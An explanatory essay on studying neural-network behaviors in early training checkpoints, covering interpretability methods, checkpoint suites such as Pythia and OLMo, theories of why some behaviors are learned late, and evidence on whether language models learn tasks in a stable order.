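# Using early training checkpoints to isolate behaviors by how hard they are to learn

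## The proposal to study a behavior in a weaker version of the model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network does some task well, such as predicting the next word. The people who train a network choose the data and the procedure, but they do not write the resulting program. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that program from the network's internal workings. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the field's history back to studies of small networks in the 1980s and earlier, and give a chapter to how networks change during training.

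Most experiments in the field use the finished network. A researcher can instead experiment on a weaker version of it, such as a checkpoint from early in training. The checkpoint lacks whatever the network learned later, so fewer other mechanisms may interfere with studying a single behavior.

### Loss, checkpoints, circuits and interventions

Most of the relevant evidence comes from language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Trott's *How a model got its weights* gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and". A model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a good model gives "sugar" a high one. The loss on that token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and the training loss is the average over many contexts. A network that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens would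 have a loss of ln 50,304, or about 10.8. Training lowers the loss, but because it is an average over grammar, word meaning and much else, a smooth fall shows little about when a model learned any one of these.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Training teams save checkpoints so that they can restart a run after a fault. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM360* that checkpoints are also useful for research. A checkpoint sweep runs the same experiment on a series of checkpoints from one training run.

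A behavior is a regularity in a model's output, such as copying a repeated phrase or making a verb agree with its subject. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a behavior. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of a circuit as a small subset of the model's components and connections that on its own achieves much of the whole model's performance on the task.

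Researchers confirm a circuit by changing something inside the network and observing the output. One method, ablation, switches a component off. Another, activation patching, takes three runs. Researchers first run the model on a normal prompt, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and store the internal activity. They then run it on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant signal, "The key to the cabinet". In the third run, they repeat one of the prompts but replace one component's activity with its activity from the other prompt, and check whether the model's prediction shifts between "are" and "is". Putting the altered activity into the normal run tests whether the component is necessary, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient.

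### Why an apparent circuit may consist of pieces of others

Components of a trained network rarely contribute to only one behavior. An attention head that helps with verb agreement may also help with copying names, so switching it off disrupts both. Interventions therefore nearly always make the network worse at things the researcher was not studying.

In *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments* (January 2025), the interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob describes two situations that are hard to tell apart because there are so many parameters to adjust. In one, the intervention picks out a few real circuits that carry out the behavior, with some collateral damage. In the other, the experimenter has pushed the network messily toward the behavior and assembled bits of unrelated circuits into something that looks coherent, so any neat properties of the result are artefacts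 of the experiment's design.

Later experiments on circuit discovery give this worry some support. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which the prompt has the form A B C D … A B C and the correct next token is D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, repeated the search three times per condition, and collected 75 circuits from five models. The circuits for rare and common tokens differed in structure, but connections specific to one frequency band also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The search had apparently been choosing among interchangeable subgraphs. This is a weaker problem than the one Vaintrob feared, since the circuits did perform the task and, according to the tests, shared one computation. Still, a subgraph can pass the usual checks even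 when many of its particular connections are arbitrary results of the search.

### Vaintrob's dial

Vaintrob's proposed remedy starts from the idea, in *Dmitry's Koan* (2025), that an interpretation only makes sense at a stated level of precision, and that researchers should be able to vary that level. A table of which words tend to follow which short phrases already accounts for most of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a large language model, but it doesn't explain the model. At the other extreme, an explanation that covered every memorized quotation and every bit of noise in the weights would not be useful.

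To do so, imagine a family of models M_c with a dial c. At c = 0 the model is untrained and its outputs are random; its loss L_0 is the baseline. At c = 1 it is the model under study, with loss L_1. (The dial notionally continues past 1 toward a perfect predictor, which nobody has to build.) Models with c below 1 are degradations of the original. Neighboring settings should have similar weights and implement similar circuits, a condition that training checkpoints meet if c stands for the fraction of training completed. The experimenter then picks a target loss L between L_0 and L_1 and proceeds as follows:

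1. Measure the loss L_c at a range of settings below 1.
2. Find the setting at which L_c is approximately equal to L.
3. Run the interpretability experiment on the model at that setting.

Vaintrob looks for a degradation setting at which the intervention no longer significantly damages the model's performance but still produces the effect that the researcher originally observed. A good degradation probably keeps a subset of the original network's circuits and adds few new ones. If both conditions hold, the model has little complexity left that could support a spurious explanation, so the researcher has better grounds for thinking that the circuit is real.

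Each sign is weak evidence without the other. An intervention can't do much damage to an untrained network, because the network has no performance to lose, and for the same reason it should do somewhat less damage to any weaker model. The effect was already present in the full model, which is what prompted the question. The result is informative when the damage nearly vanishes and the effect keeps most of its size in the same setting.

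In the discussion under *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob suggests degrading the model as much as possible while the effect remains visible, using a degradation method that wasn't designed for that experiment. The post also sketches how degraded models could apply to earlier patching experiments, which had suggested that a transformer gathers contextual information in its early layers and only post-processes it in the late ones. Patching raises the loss, so this claim can never hold exactly in the full model. But if a degraded model's own loss were about equal to the loss after patching the late layers, the claim would hold at that level of precision.

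The recipe is a suggestion. Vaintrob calls the account of it a small, idealized sketch, and neither post reports trying it. Measuring even the loss at many settings of a large model takes a lot of compute, and Vaintrob grants that loss may be a poor measure of precision. For example, some networks can easily lower their loss by scaling up their largest output scores, which has nothing to do with the circuits they contain.

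### What an early checkpoint removes

A model can be weakened in several ways, which remove different things. Vaintrob prefers tempering, which samples noisy variants of the trained weights at a chosen loss, and expects it to remove small nuisances such as memorized passages or odd associations of the test sentences. Pruning sets some weights or components to zero. Early checkpoints remove effects that are "hard to learn", because the network has not learned them yet. Ideally, an experimenter would use more than one method to remove different classes of confounders, which are other mechanisms that affect the same measurement and can be mistaken for the behavior or hide it.

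The proposal draws on an analogy from physics. Someone who wants to study hydrogen atoms but has only hydrogen gas can heat the gas until the molecules break up, leaving only the atoms. In physics, the forces involved operate at temperatures many orders of magnitude apart, so one structure can disappear completely before the next is affected. Behaviors in a neural network probably have no such separation, and Vaintrob expects most of them to decay more messily, with a clean result plausible only for simple circuits.

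Vaintrob thinks checkpoints are probably the wrong tool for telling general behaviors from memorized ones, because a network often learns less general behaviors first and generalizes later. Using an earlier checkpoint would then discard the general mechanism and keep the narrow one, the reverse of what the experimenter wants. Vaintrob suggests this could be useful in combination with tempering, since tempering an early checkpoint might remove behaviors on both sides of a range of interest. For checkpoints alone, though, the doubt is serious, because their value depends on which confounder the researcher is trying to remove and when the network learned it.

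### The earlier case for studying training history

Other researchers had already argued for experiments on checkpoints, for a somewhat different reason. In her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, criticizes explaining a network from its final state while ignoring how it got there. She compares the resulting explanations to just-so stories about how the leopard got its spots. A structure in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never had a function. Intervening on the structure does not always show whether it has a function, because interventions put the network into unusual states, where it can behave erratically whether or not the altered part mattered. Saphra advised running any analysis of a trained model on several intermediate checkpoints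 as well.

The standard example is selective neurons in image classifiers, which respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming, Saphra explained in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), although the neurons had looked like an obvious place to start interpreting a network. In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, describe them as a remnant of early training. Saphra also suggested a test that requires a training history, which is to check whether a structure arises at the same time as the function it is thought to be responsible for.

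Trott describes a sweep that applies this test and adds an intervention. The behavior was distinguishing the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". It appeared rather sharply after about 1,000 training steps. In a small model, certain attention heads began to attend to the disambiguating word at about the same time. Trott and a co-author then ablated these heads at every checkpoint. The ablation had no effect before the model learned the behavior, but hurt performance afterward. In larger models, ablating single heads had less effect because several heads contributed to the behavior.

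Saphra and Trott use checkpoints to find out where a mechanism in the final model came from. Vaintrob's use depends on a stronger assumption, that the early checkpoint contains the final model's own mechanism in a cleaner form. A sweep across checkpoints can show when a head starts to matter without showing that the head performed its function in isolation at that point.

### Public checkpoints and their spacing

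A sweep depends on which checkpoints training teams have released. Researchers most often use Pythia, a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same data in the same order, then repeated the whole set on a version of the data without near-duplicates. Each of the 16 models has 154 checkpoints, saved at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

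The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) released the OLMo series. The original *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the intermediate checkpoints from every training stage for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The LLM360 project began with two models of about 7 billion parameters, Amber and CrystalCoder, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) extended it to 65 billion. The table gives the checkpoint spacing for the main options, using the average where a release states only the number of checkpoints.

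| Models | Spacing during initial training | Earliest part of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 12B | 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) | Steps 0, 1, 2, 4 … 512 |
| OLMo 2 1B, early-training set | 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens), up to step 37,000 | Nothing between steps 0 and 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1,000 steps (about 4 billion tokens) | Nothing between steps 0 and 1,000 |
| Amber 7B | About 3.5 billion tokens | No extra early checkpoints |
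| CrystalCoder 7B | About 10 billion tokens | No extra early checkpoints |
| SmolLM3 | 40,000 steps (94 billion tokens) | No extra early checkpoints |

Released checkpoints can be too far apart to capture changes early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the matrix that turns a model's last internal state into scores for each token. In three Pythia models, this matrix reorganized most between steps 512 and 1,600. Pythia has only two checkpoints in that window, at steps 512 and 1,000, and most other suites have at most one. Researchers also tend to use fewer checkpoints than the suites provide. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) covered nine models from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families with about 20 checkpoints each, or one for roughly every 20 billion tokens, so the whole window falls between two neighboring samples.

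The released checkpoints also have practical faults. AI2 produced the early checkpoints of its 1B model in a rerun, and *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* states that they are not identical to the original run. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the step-116,000 checkpoint of Pythia 1B is defective, so an apparent jump there is not a real finding. Outsiders mostly cannot use the method on the most capable commercial models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely give access to intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

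### Four premises

Suppose a researcher wants to study behavior B without a confounder C. The emergence time of a behavior is the first checkpoint at which it passes a stated performance threshold. Write t_B and t_C for the emergence times of B and C. The researcher needs a saved checkpoint t such that

t_B ≤ t < t_C,

and needs B at time t to be the same thing as B in the final model. This comes to four premises.

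1. Behaviors arrive in a stable order. Within one run a researcher can simply measure the order. But if it changes with the random starting weights, the model's size or the data, a finding about B without C applies to that run only, and nobody can predict which checkpoint to use in the next one.

2. There is a usable gap between the behaviors. If B and C both emerge between two saved checkpoints, the order exists but the sweep cannot exploit it. Gradual learning causes a related difficulty, since C may already influence the measurement well before it passes its threshold.

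3. The behavior arrives before its confounder. When C comes first, every checkpoint that contains B contains C as well, and finer spacing does not help. A researcher also has to establish that C is absent inside the network and not merely in its outputs. He and colleagues took the internal state of Pythia 1B at step 1,000 for "The keys to the cabinet". The model's own output matrix at that step preferred "is", but the final model's matrix, applied to the same state, preferred "are". A confounder could likewise be present internally before any output test detects it.

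4. The early checkpoint does what the final model does. The same score on a test can come from a cruder mechanism that later training replaces, in which case the researcher has isolated something cleanly but learned little about the finished network. The selective neurons in image classifiers are a warning here, since they form early and the trained network does better without them.

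## What it means for a behavior to be hard to learn

Early checkpoints are supposed to remove whatever is "hard to learn". The phrase can mean at least four things, and a researcher who confuses them may choose a checkpoint that removes the wrong mechanism.

### Four meanings of "hard"

In the plainest sense, a behavior is hard to learn if it emerges late, meaning that the network passes the performance threshold for it only after many training steps. A checkpoint sweep measures this delay directly but doesn't explain it.

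A behavior is complex if the network needs a lot of information to store it. One measure of complexity is the number of bits in the shortest description of the behavior. Another is the number of directions in weight space that the data must constrain, which the local learning coefficient estimates. A thousand unrelated facts are more complex than one spelling rule that covers a thousand words.

A behavior has a weak training signal if learning it lowers the average loss only slightly, either because the behavior rarely matters or because it reduces the loss little when it does. For example, if a behavior matters for one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on that token by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.0002.

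A behavior is fragile if it fails after light damage to the finished network, such as the pruning of a few weights. Fragility need not have much to do with training history. Redundancy like that among the attention heads in Trott's larger models would protect a behavior whether it emerged early or late in training.

A rare and intricate behavior may well be hard in all four ways. Small models with known mathematics are useful because a researcher can vary one property while holding another fixed.

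### Two patterns in a linear network

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how a very simple network learns. It has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, and its units only multiply by weights and add. The network can compute only what a single layer could, but it learns quite differently.

If the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the training data reduce to a list of separate patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. Its strength s, a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, reflects how strongly the two go together. Let a be the amount of the pattern that the network has learned so far, which starts near zero and ends at s.

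The value of a is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. The gradient on each of them is proportional to the other one, so while both are small, neither moves much. If the two start out equal, the result is

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then fast, then slow again as the remaining error s − a disappears. From a starting value a₀, the solution is

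a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

This is an S-shaped curve. The time the network needs to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to τ/s, so it learns stronger patterns sooner. The table shows two cases with a₀ = 0.001.

| Strengths of the two patterns | Checkpoint | Share of stronger pattern learned | Share of weaker pattern learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | t = 2τ | 98% | 5% |
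| 1.2 and 1 | t = 3.2τ | 64% | 38% |

With strengths of 3 and 1, the network has learned nearly all of the stronger pattern and almost none of the weaker one at the 2τ checkpoint. With strengths of 1.2 and 1, it still learns the stronger pattern first, but no checkpoint separates the two. The difference between the shares learned peaks at about 27 percentage points, and by the time the network has learned 90% of the stronger pattern, it has also learned 70% of the weaker one.

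The equation also shows how much stronger one pattern must be than the other for a checkpoint to separate them. Suppose a usable checkpoint must have at least 90% of one pattern and at most 10% of the other. With a starting value of 0.001, one pattern must be about 2.1 times as strong as the other. With 0.000001, the value Saxe and colleagues used in a simulation, 1.4 times is enough. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait before each rise but hardly change how long the rise takes, so the rises overlap less.

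All the patterns here are equally complex, since each needs one weight in each layer (once the weights are expressed in terms of the patterns), and only their training signals differ. Learning a pattern of strength s reduces the error by an amount proportional to s², so learning the pattern of strength 3 reduces it nine times as much as learning the pattern of strength 1. A simple behavior can therefore emerge late if its training signal is weak.

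The staggered timing also depends on the network having two layers. With one layer, the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a, and at any moment the network would have learned the same share of every pattern, about 63% at t = τ. The patterns would differ in strength as much as before, but no checkpoint would contain one without the other.

The exact solution assumes starting weights that keep the patterns from interacting. In simulation, linear networks with small random starting weights still followed the predicted curves closely, and so did a nonlinear network on the same task. Saxe and colleagues caution that the nonlinear result probably depends on the problem.

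### A short rule that takes a long time to find

Parity is the standard example of a rule that is short to write down and slow to learn. In one version, random strings of 100 bits are each labeled by whether three particular positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. There are 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100, so specifying the right three takes log₂ 161,700, or about 17 bits.

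The rule doesn't require much data either. A computer could find it by checking every choice of three positions against 24 random examples. Each wrong choice agrees with a label only half the time, so there is about a 1% chance that at least one wrong choice fits all 24.

Gradient descent, however, gets very little guidance from these examples. The parity of the wrong set of bits has no correlation with the parity of the right set, so a learner that has found two of the three bits predicts no better than one that has found none. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) cites a lower bound for methods that, like gradient descent, learn from noisy averages over the data. Such methods need a number of queries that grows at least as fast as nᵏ to find k relevant bits out of n, and nᵏ is a million for 3 bits out of 100.

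Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of small networks on strings of 10 to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. For every combination of settings in their main experiments, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. In most setups, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly.

During the plateau, the networks' weights moved steadily in a way that predicted the later success, which suggests the networks were not searching at random. Random search would also sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs of one setup did. A confounder could therefore be partly built before output tests detect it, as verb agreement was in Pythia 1B.

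Parity also shows that "weak training signal" is ambiguous, since it can mean either a small eventual reduction in loss or a small gradient at the start of training. Solving parity raises accuracy from 50% to 100% and lowers the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69 per example, the maximum for an evenly split yes-or-no label. Yet the gradient toward the solution is tiny at the start of training. In the linear network, s determines both the loss reduction and the gradient, so the two meanings can't be told apart.

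If coin flips replace the parity labels on 1,000 strings, no rule connects the labels to the strings, so the shortest description of the labels is almost always the full list. That takes 1,000 bits, nearly 60 times as many as the parity rule. Yet a large enough network can memorize the list quickly, because it can fit each label more or less separately, and each one it fits lowers the loss right away.

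Barak and colleagues saw both kinds of learning in the same run when they trained networks repeatedly on a small, fixed set of parity examples. The networks first memorized the training labels and only later learned the rule that let them predict new ones, a delay that researchers call grokking. A checkpoint from between these two points contains the memorized answers but not the rule. Memorizing before learning the rule is the order Vaintrob worried about, and the opposite of what ranking the two by description length would have predicted.

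Parity is an extreme case because the parts of the solution don't help until all of them are in place. Barak and colleagues leave open how often tasks such as language modeling require this kind of search. If they do require it, researchers studying checkpoints could not identify these searches from how complex the finished behavior is.

### Simplicity bias in image classifiers

On ordinary image data, complexity seems to affect learning order considerably, although parity might suggest that it has no effect. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones, or instead of them, which is called simplicity bias.

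In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks learn simple functions before complex ones. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, updates the weights after each small random batch of examples. The simplest model in the comparison was a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels and compares it with a threshold. If networks learn simple functions first, a linear classifier should account for nearly everything an early network gets right.

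Accuracy alone can't settle this, because two classifiers that are each right 70% of the time may be right about different images. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore used mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let Y be the true label, F the network's prediction and L the linear classifier's prediction. Their measure is

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

The first term measures how much information the network's prediction gives about the label. The second measures how much it still gives once the linear prediction is known. If μ equals the first term, the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

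The tasks included telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and separating ten kinds of photographs into two groups of five. On one photograph task, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance at the step where the network first performed as well as the classifier. A made-up classifier with the same accuracy but randomly placed errors explained only 31%.

That comparison somewhat favors the linear account, because several linear classifiers do about equally well on this task and the researchers chose the one that best matched the network at that step. They did not fit the random classifier to anything. On the other tasks, they could compare the network with a single best linear classifier, and they saw the same general behavior.

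After this first phase, the network improved in ways the linear classifier could not explain, but μ stayed roughly level, even when training continued until the network fitted every training example. The network apparently kept what it had learned early. This result is encouraging for the use of checkpoints, though it concerns the network's predictions and not the mechanism behind them.

Nakkiran and colleagues then repeated the test on the same photographs with an 18-layer network, comparing it with smaller convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. At the corresponding step, the six-layer network explained 72% of the larger network's performance, compared with 40% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. The separation was less clean than in the earlier test, perhaps partly because the number of layers is a rough measure of complexity. The researchers say the correct measure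 is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and the starting weights.

The "instead of" part of the definition matters when several features predict the label equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports tests that scrambled one group of features at a time in such data. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but they still classified perfectly when all the complex features were scrambled. The result held for several architectures and for both artificial and image data.

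A checkpoint sweep would find no emergence time for complex features that a network never comes to use. If the simple feature it uses instead is only a shortcut, an easy cue unrelated to the real task, the researcher may never get a checkpoint with the intended behavior.

### Learning one unit at a time

Nakkiran and colleagues did not explain why networks are nearly linear early in training. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) propose a mechanism for a broader kind of simplicity in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They call a function simple if a network can express it with few units, which can be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads.

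The account depends on saddles, which are points in weight space where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Training slows near a saddle, which produces a plateau in the loss curve. Zhang and colleagues explain the sequence of plateaus in three steps.

1. Large networks contain the solutions of small ones. Take the best solution available to a network with one hidden unit, copy it into a network with 100 units, and set the other 99 to zero. The large network now computes the same function, and in many architectures the gradient there is still zero. Since the other units could lower the loss further, the point is usually a saddle.

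2. A large network can behave like a small one for a while. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical and do the work of one. A unit with all its weights at zero stays there in many architectures. Training that starts exactly in such an arrangement never leaves it, and training that starts close by can stay close for some time.

3. Training from small random weights tends to approach these arrangements, because some part of the network grows much faster than the rest. It then settles near the one-unit solution, eventually escapes, approaches the two-unit solution, and so on.

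What grows fastest depends on the architecture. In the linear network, the strongest pattern in the data grows fastest, as in the earlier calculation. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention used in transformers, the fastest-growing head is the one that happens to start with the largest weights. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². If one head starts at 0.011 and another at 0.010, the first reaches 1 when the second is still at about 0.1, so a 10% difference at the start becomes a tenfold difference.

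If this account applies, an early checkpoint is much like a smaller network, with one or two heads doing all the computation, which would make it easier for interpretability researchers to study. The account also suggests that two training runs might learn the same things in the same order but store them in different heads, since which head grows first is random.

The mechanism has clear limits, several of which Zhang and colleagues demonstrated themselves:

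- If all patterns in a linear network are equally strong, it learns them together after a single plateau.
- Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus, and with large enough random weights the stages generally disappear.
- In linear self-attention, adding heads shortens the plateaus, because the largest starting weights are then closer together. Wider models of this type would leave a researcher less room between stages.
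- Networks built on the tanh function, which is nearly linear around zero, begin in a similar way but probably do not go on to visit a sequence of saddles.

The proofs about solutions inside larger networks apply to deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between these solutions covers only two-layer networks. Simulations showed similar stages in many deeper networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proved a related result for the first escape in deep networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. In the fastest escape direction, the weight matrices of the deeper layers tend toward a single dominant pattern. This supports the idea that deep networks start simple, but not that they go through the whole sequence of stages.

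How long a pattern takes to learn also depends on the training algorithm. The theory above assumes plain gradient descent, but language models mostly use other algorithms. Adam has long been the default, and DeepSeek-V4 used a newer one, Muon. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyzes a simplified Muon on the same kind of linear network. Muon rescales each update so that the weights for every pattern grow at the same speed. Since a is the product of two such weights, it grows as the square of time, and the network finishes learning a pattern after a time proportional to √s.

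Switching from plain gradient descent to simplified Muon reverses the order in which the network finishes learning the two patterns. Under plain gradient descent, the network had learned 98% of the pattern with strength 3 by the time it had learned 5% of the pattern with strength 1. Under simplified Muon, it had learned only a third of the stronger pattern when it finished the weaker one. The data and architecture were the same in both cases, so which pattern is harder to learn depends on the optimizer.

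Dragutinović and colleagues looked for the same effect in a nonlinear network, using the full Muon algorithm and images of handwritten digits. They added a bright pixel to each training image, and the pixel's position indicated the label. The network relied on the digit alone for much longer with SGD than with Muon. By the time the Muon network's accuracy on digits without the pixel peaked, it was already making noticeable use of the pixel. An early checkpoint from the SGD run would therefore isolate digit recognition better. When the pixel was bright enough, however, Muon had the advantage.

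### Does "simple" just mean "learned early"?

If "simple" only means "learned early", then "networks learn simple functions first" is true by definition, and it wouldn't help anyone choose a checkpoint in a model they had not yet examined.

The objection fails if researchers can measure simplicity without looking at the training run whose order they want to explain, and in artificial tasks they can. In the linear network, s comes from the data alone. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which each input had one coordinate where a single threshold separated the classes and another where the classes alternated in three bands. Researchers choose the number of bands when they design the dataset. The networks could have shown no preference for the simpler, single-threshold coordinate, but they favored it even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin.

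Researchers can also measure the complexity of a function by compressing a list of its outputs. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* cites work that used Lempel-Ziv complexity, a standard measure of this kind, and found that networks were more likely to learn functions with more compressible outputs. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes related work in which researchers estimated how likely each function was to result from choosing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. The estimates correlated well with how often SGD found each function. Random choice has no early or late stage, so the preference for simple functions can't be just a matter of timing. For the same reason, the result explains which function a network ends up with better than it explains the order of learning.

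Leap complexity, from *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), is a more useful measure for learning order. It counts how many new input variables a learner must discover at once to make progress. With inputs of +1 and −1, the product x₁x₂x₃ is a three-bit parity. A learner has to find all three variables together, so its leap is 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same product, but its leap is only 1, because the learner can find x₁, then x₂, then x₃. The paper conjectures that the exponent in the training time grows with the leap, and proves a version of this for two-layer networks under technical assumptions.

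The two functions also show that a behavior's difficulty depends on the training data. The same product is much easier to learn when the data reward learning its parts. A language behavior might likewise emerge early in one model and late in another because only the first model's training data contained useful intermediate steps.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, come closest to the circular definition and still get a prediction out of it. They treat learning as data compression. A model has a fixed cost, which is the number of bits needed to describe it, and a running cost for each label that it fails to predict perfectly. With N training examples, the total is

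total cost = description length + N × (average bits per label).

When the number of examples N is small, describing a feature and the labels together takes fewer bits with a simple feature that predicts fairly well than with a complex feature that predicts better. This reverses when N is large. If the complex feature takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per label, the two totals are equal at 20,000 examples.

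To estimate the description length, the researchers train a network on growing amounts of data and add up its excess loss on new examples until the network stops improving. By this measure, they note, a simple model is one that a network learns quickly. They avoid circularity by measuring each feature separately and then predicting what networks will do on different data that contains all the features. To measure a feature, they shuffle the other features in the data so that only that one is useful.

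The task was to tell small digits from large ones in images that also carried a color and a watermark. The researchers could change how well each feature predicted the label, and could make the watermark more complex by increasing the number of distinct patterns a network would have to memorize. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another had a correlation of 0.976. More watermark patterns delayed the switch, as predicted.

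This is good evidence that difficulty measured in one setting can predict learning in another. Marty and colleagues trained a new network for each dataset size, however, whereas a checkpoint is a single network partway through one run. Checkpoint order and dataset size are related when a language model sees each text only once, because later checkpoints have then seen more data. But an early checkpoint usually hasn't finished learning from the data it has seen, so it may lack a feature that a network fully trained on the same data would use.

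The measure also depends on the learner. Three-bit parity takes 17 bits to write down, but a network that learns it slowly from fresh examples accumulates a lot of excess loss before it finds the rule, so Marty and colleagues' method would give it a much longer description. That longer description length is the relevant one for predicting emergence. An interpretability researcher may care more about the shorter one, which reflects how little there is to understand once the network has found the rule.

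No single definition of simplicity covers all these cases. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent, including how rapidly a function varies and how many linear pieces it has. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds that measures based on description length are difficult to compute for neural networks. Language behaviors are even harder to rank in advance. Verb agreement, for example, has no obvious number of bands or relevant bits, and its training signal depends on what else the model can already predict. For now, researchers have to measure both agreement and a confounder across checkpoints to find out which one a language model learns first.

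## Whether language models learn behaviors in a stable order

The first premise is that models learn behaviors in a stable order. If they do, a researcher could use one careful sweep to choose checkpoints in other models instead of running a full sweep on each.

### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

The broadest test so far is *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, from April 2026. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital and doing basic arithmetic. They also chained simple tasks into 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating the Spanish "hola" into English and reversing the result to get "olleh". They expected models to learn a composite task no earlier than its components, and different models to learn the tasks in a similar overall order.

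The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Adding Pythia 2.8B to the main nine models gave 45 pairs to compare. Each model had about 20 checkpoints, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. A task counted as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of the answers exactly right. The researchers then ranked the tasks by emergence time for each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

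The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. The lowest was between Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 13B, which differ in size, age and training data. A difference in data alone seems to matter less. Amber was trained mainly on ordinary text and CrystalCoder on a mixture with much more code, yet their learning orders had a correlation of 0.87.

Copying came first, followed by simple string operations, extracting facts from a passage, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic operations and simple world knowledge came later, and multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning came last.

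If the ranks behave roughly like two correlated normal variables, two models with a correlation of 0.81 will disagree about which of two randomly chosen tasks is learned first about 19% of the time. The figure is about 27% at a correlation of 0.64 and 11% at 0.93. Most of these disagreements should involve tasks that are close together in the order, so a researcher can be much more confident that models learn copying before multistep arithmetic than that they learn plurals before verb endings.

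The correlations also include tasks that a model never learned. For example, composite tasks that involved reversing a word usually stayed at zero throughout training. Unlearned tasks tie for last place, so two models that fail the same tasks count as agreeing about them. Part of the agreement therefore reflects which tasks are too hard for the models rather than when they learn the others.

The prediction about composites held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its components, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved finding a first letter. The wording of the tasks may explain some of this, since the example for the simple version gives a whole phrase, "the cat went up the tree", while the composites give a single word. Even so, a researcher can't assume that a behavior will emerge late just because it appears to require another one.

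### What counts as early

Agreement between models depends heavily on the definition of emergence. The researchers repeated the comparison with relative thresholds, which a model passes when it reaches a given fraction of its own best score on a task. The table shows the results for nine models, which form 36 pairs. The last column gives a rough estimate of reversals, calculated from the mean correlation as before.

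| A task has emerged when the model reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest correlation | Estimated reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 16% |
| 80% accuracy for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 50% of its own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 32% |
| 80% of its own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 33% |

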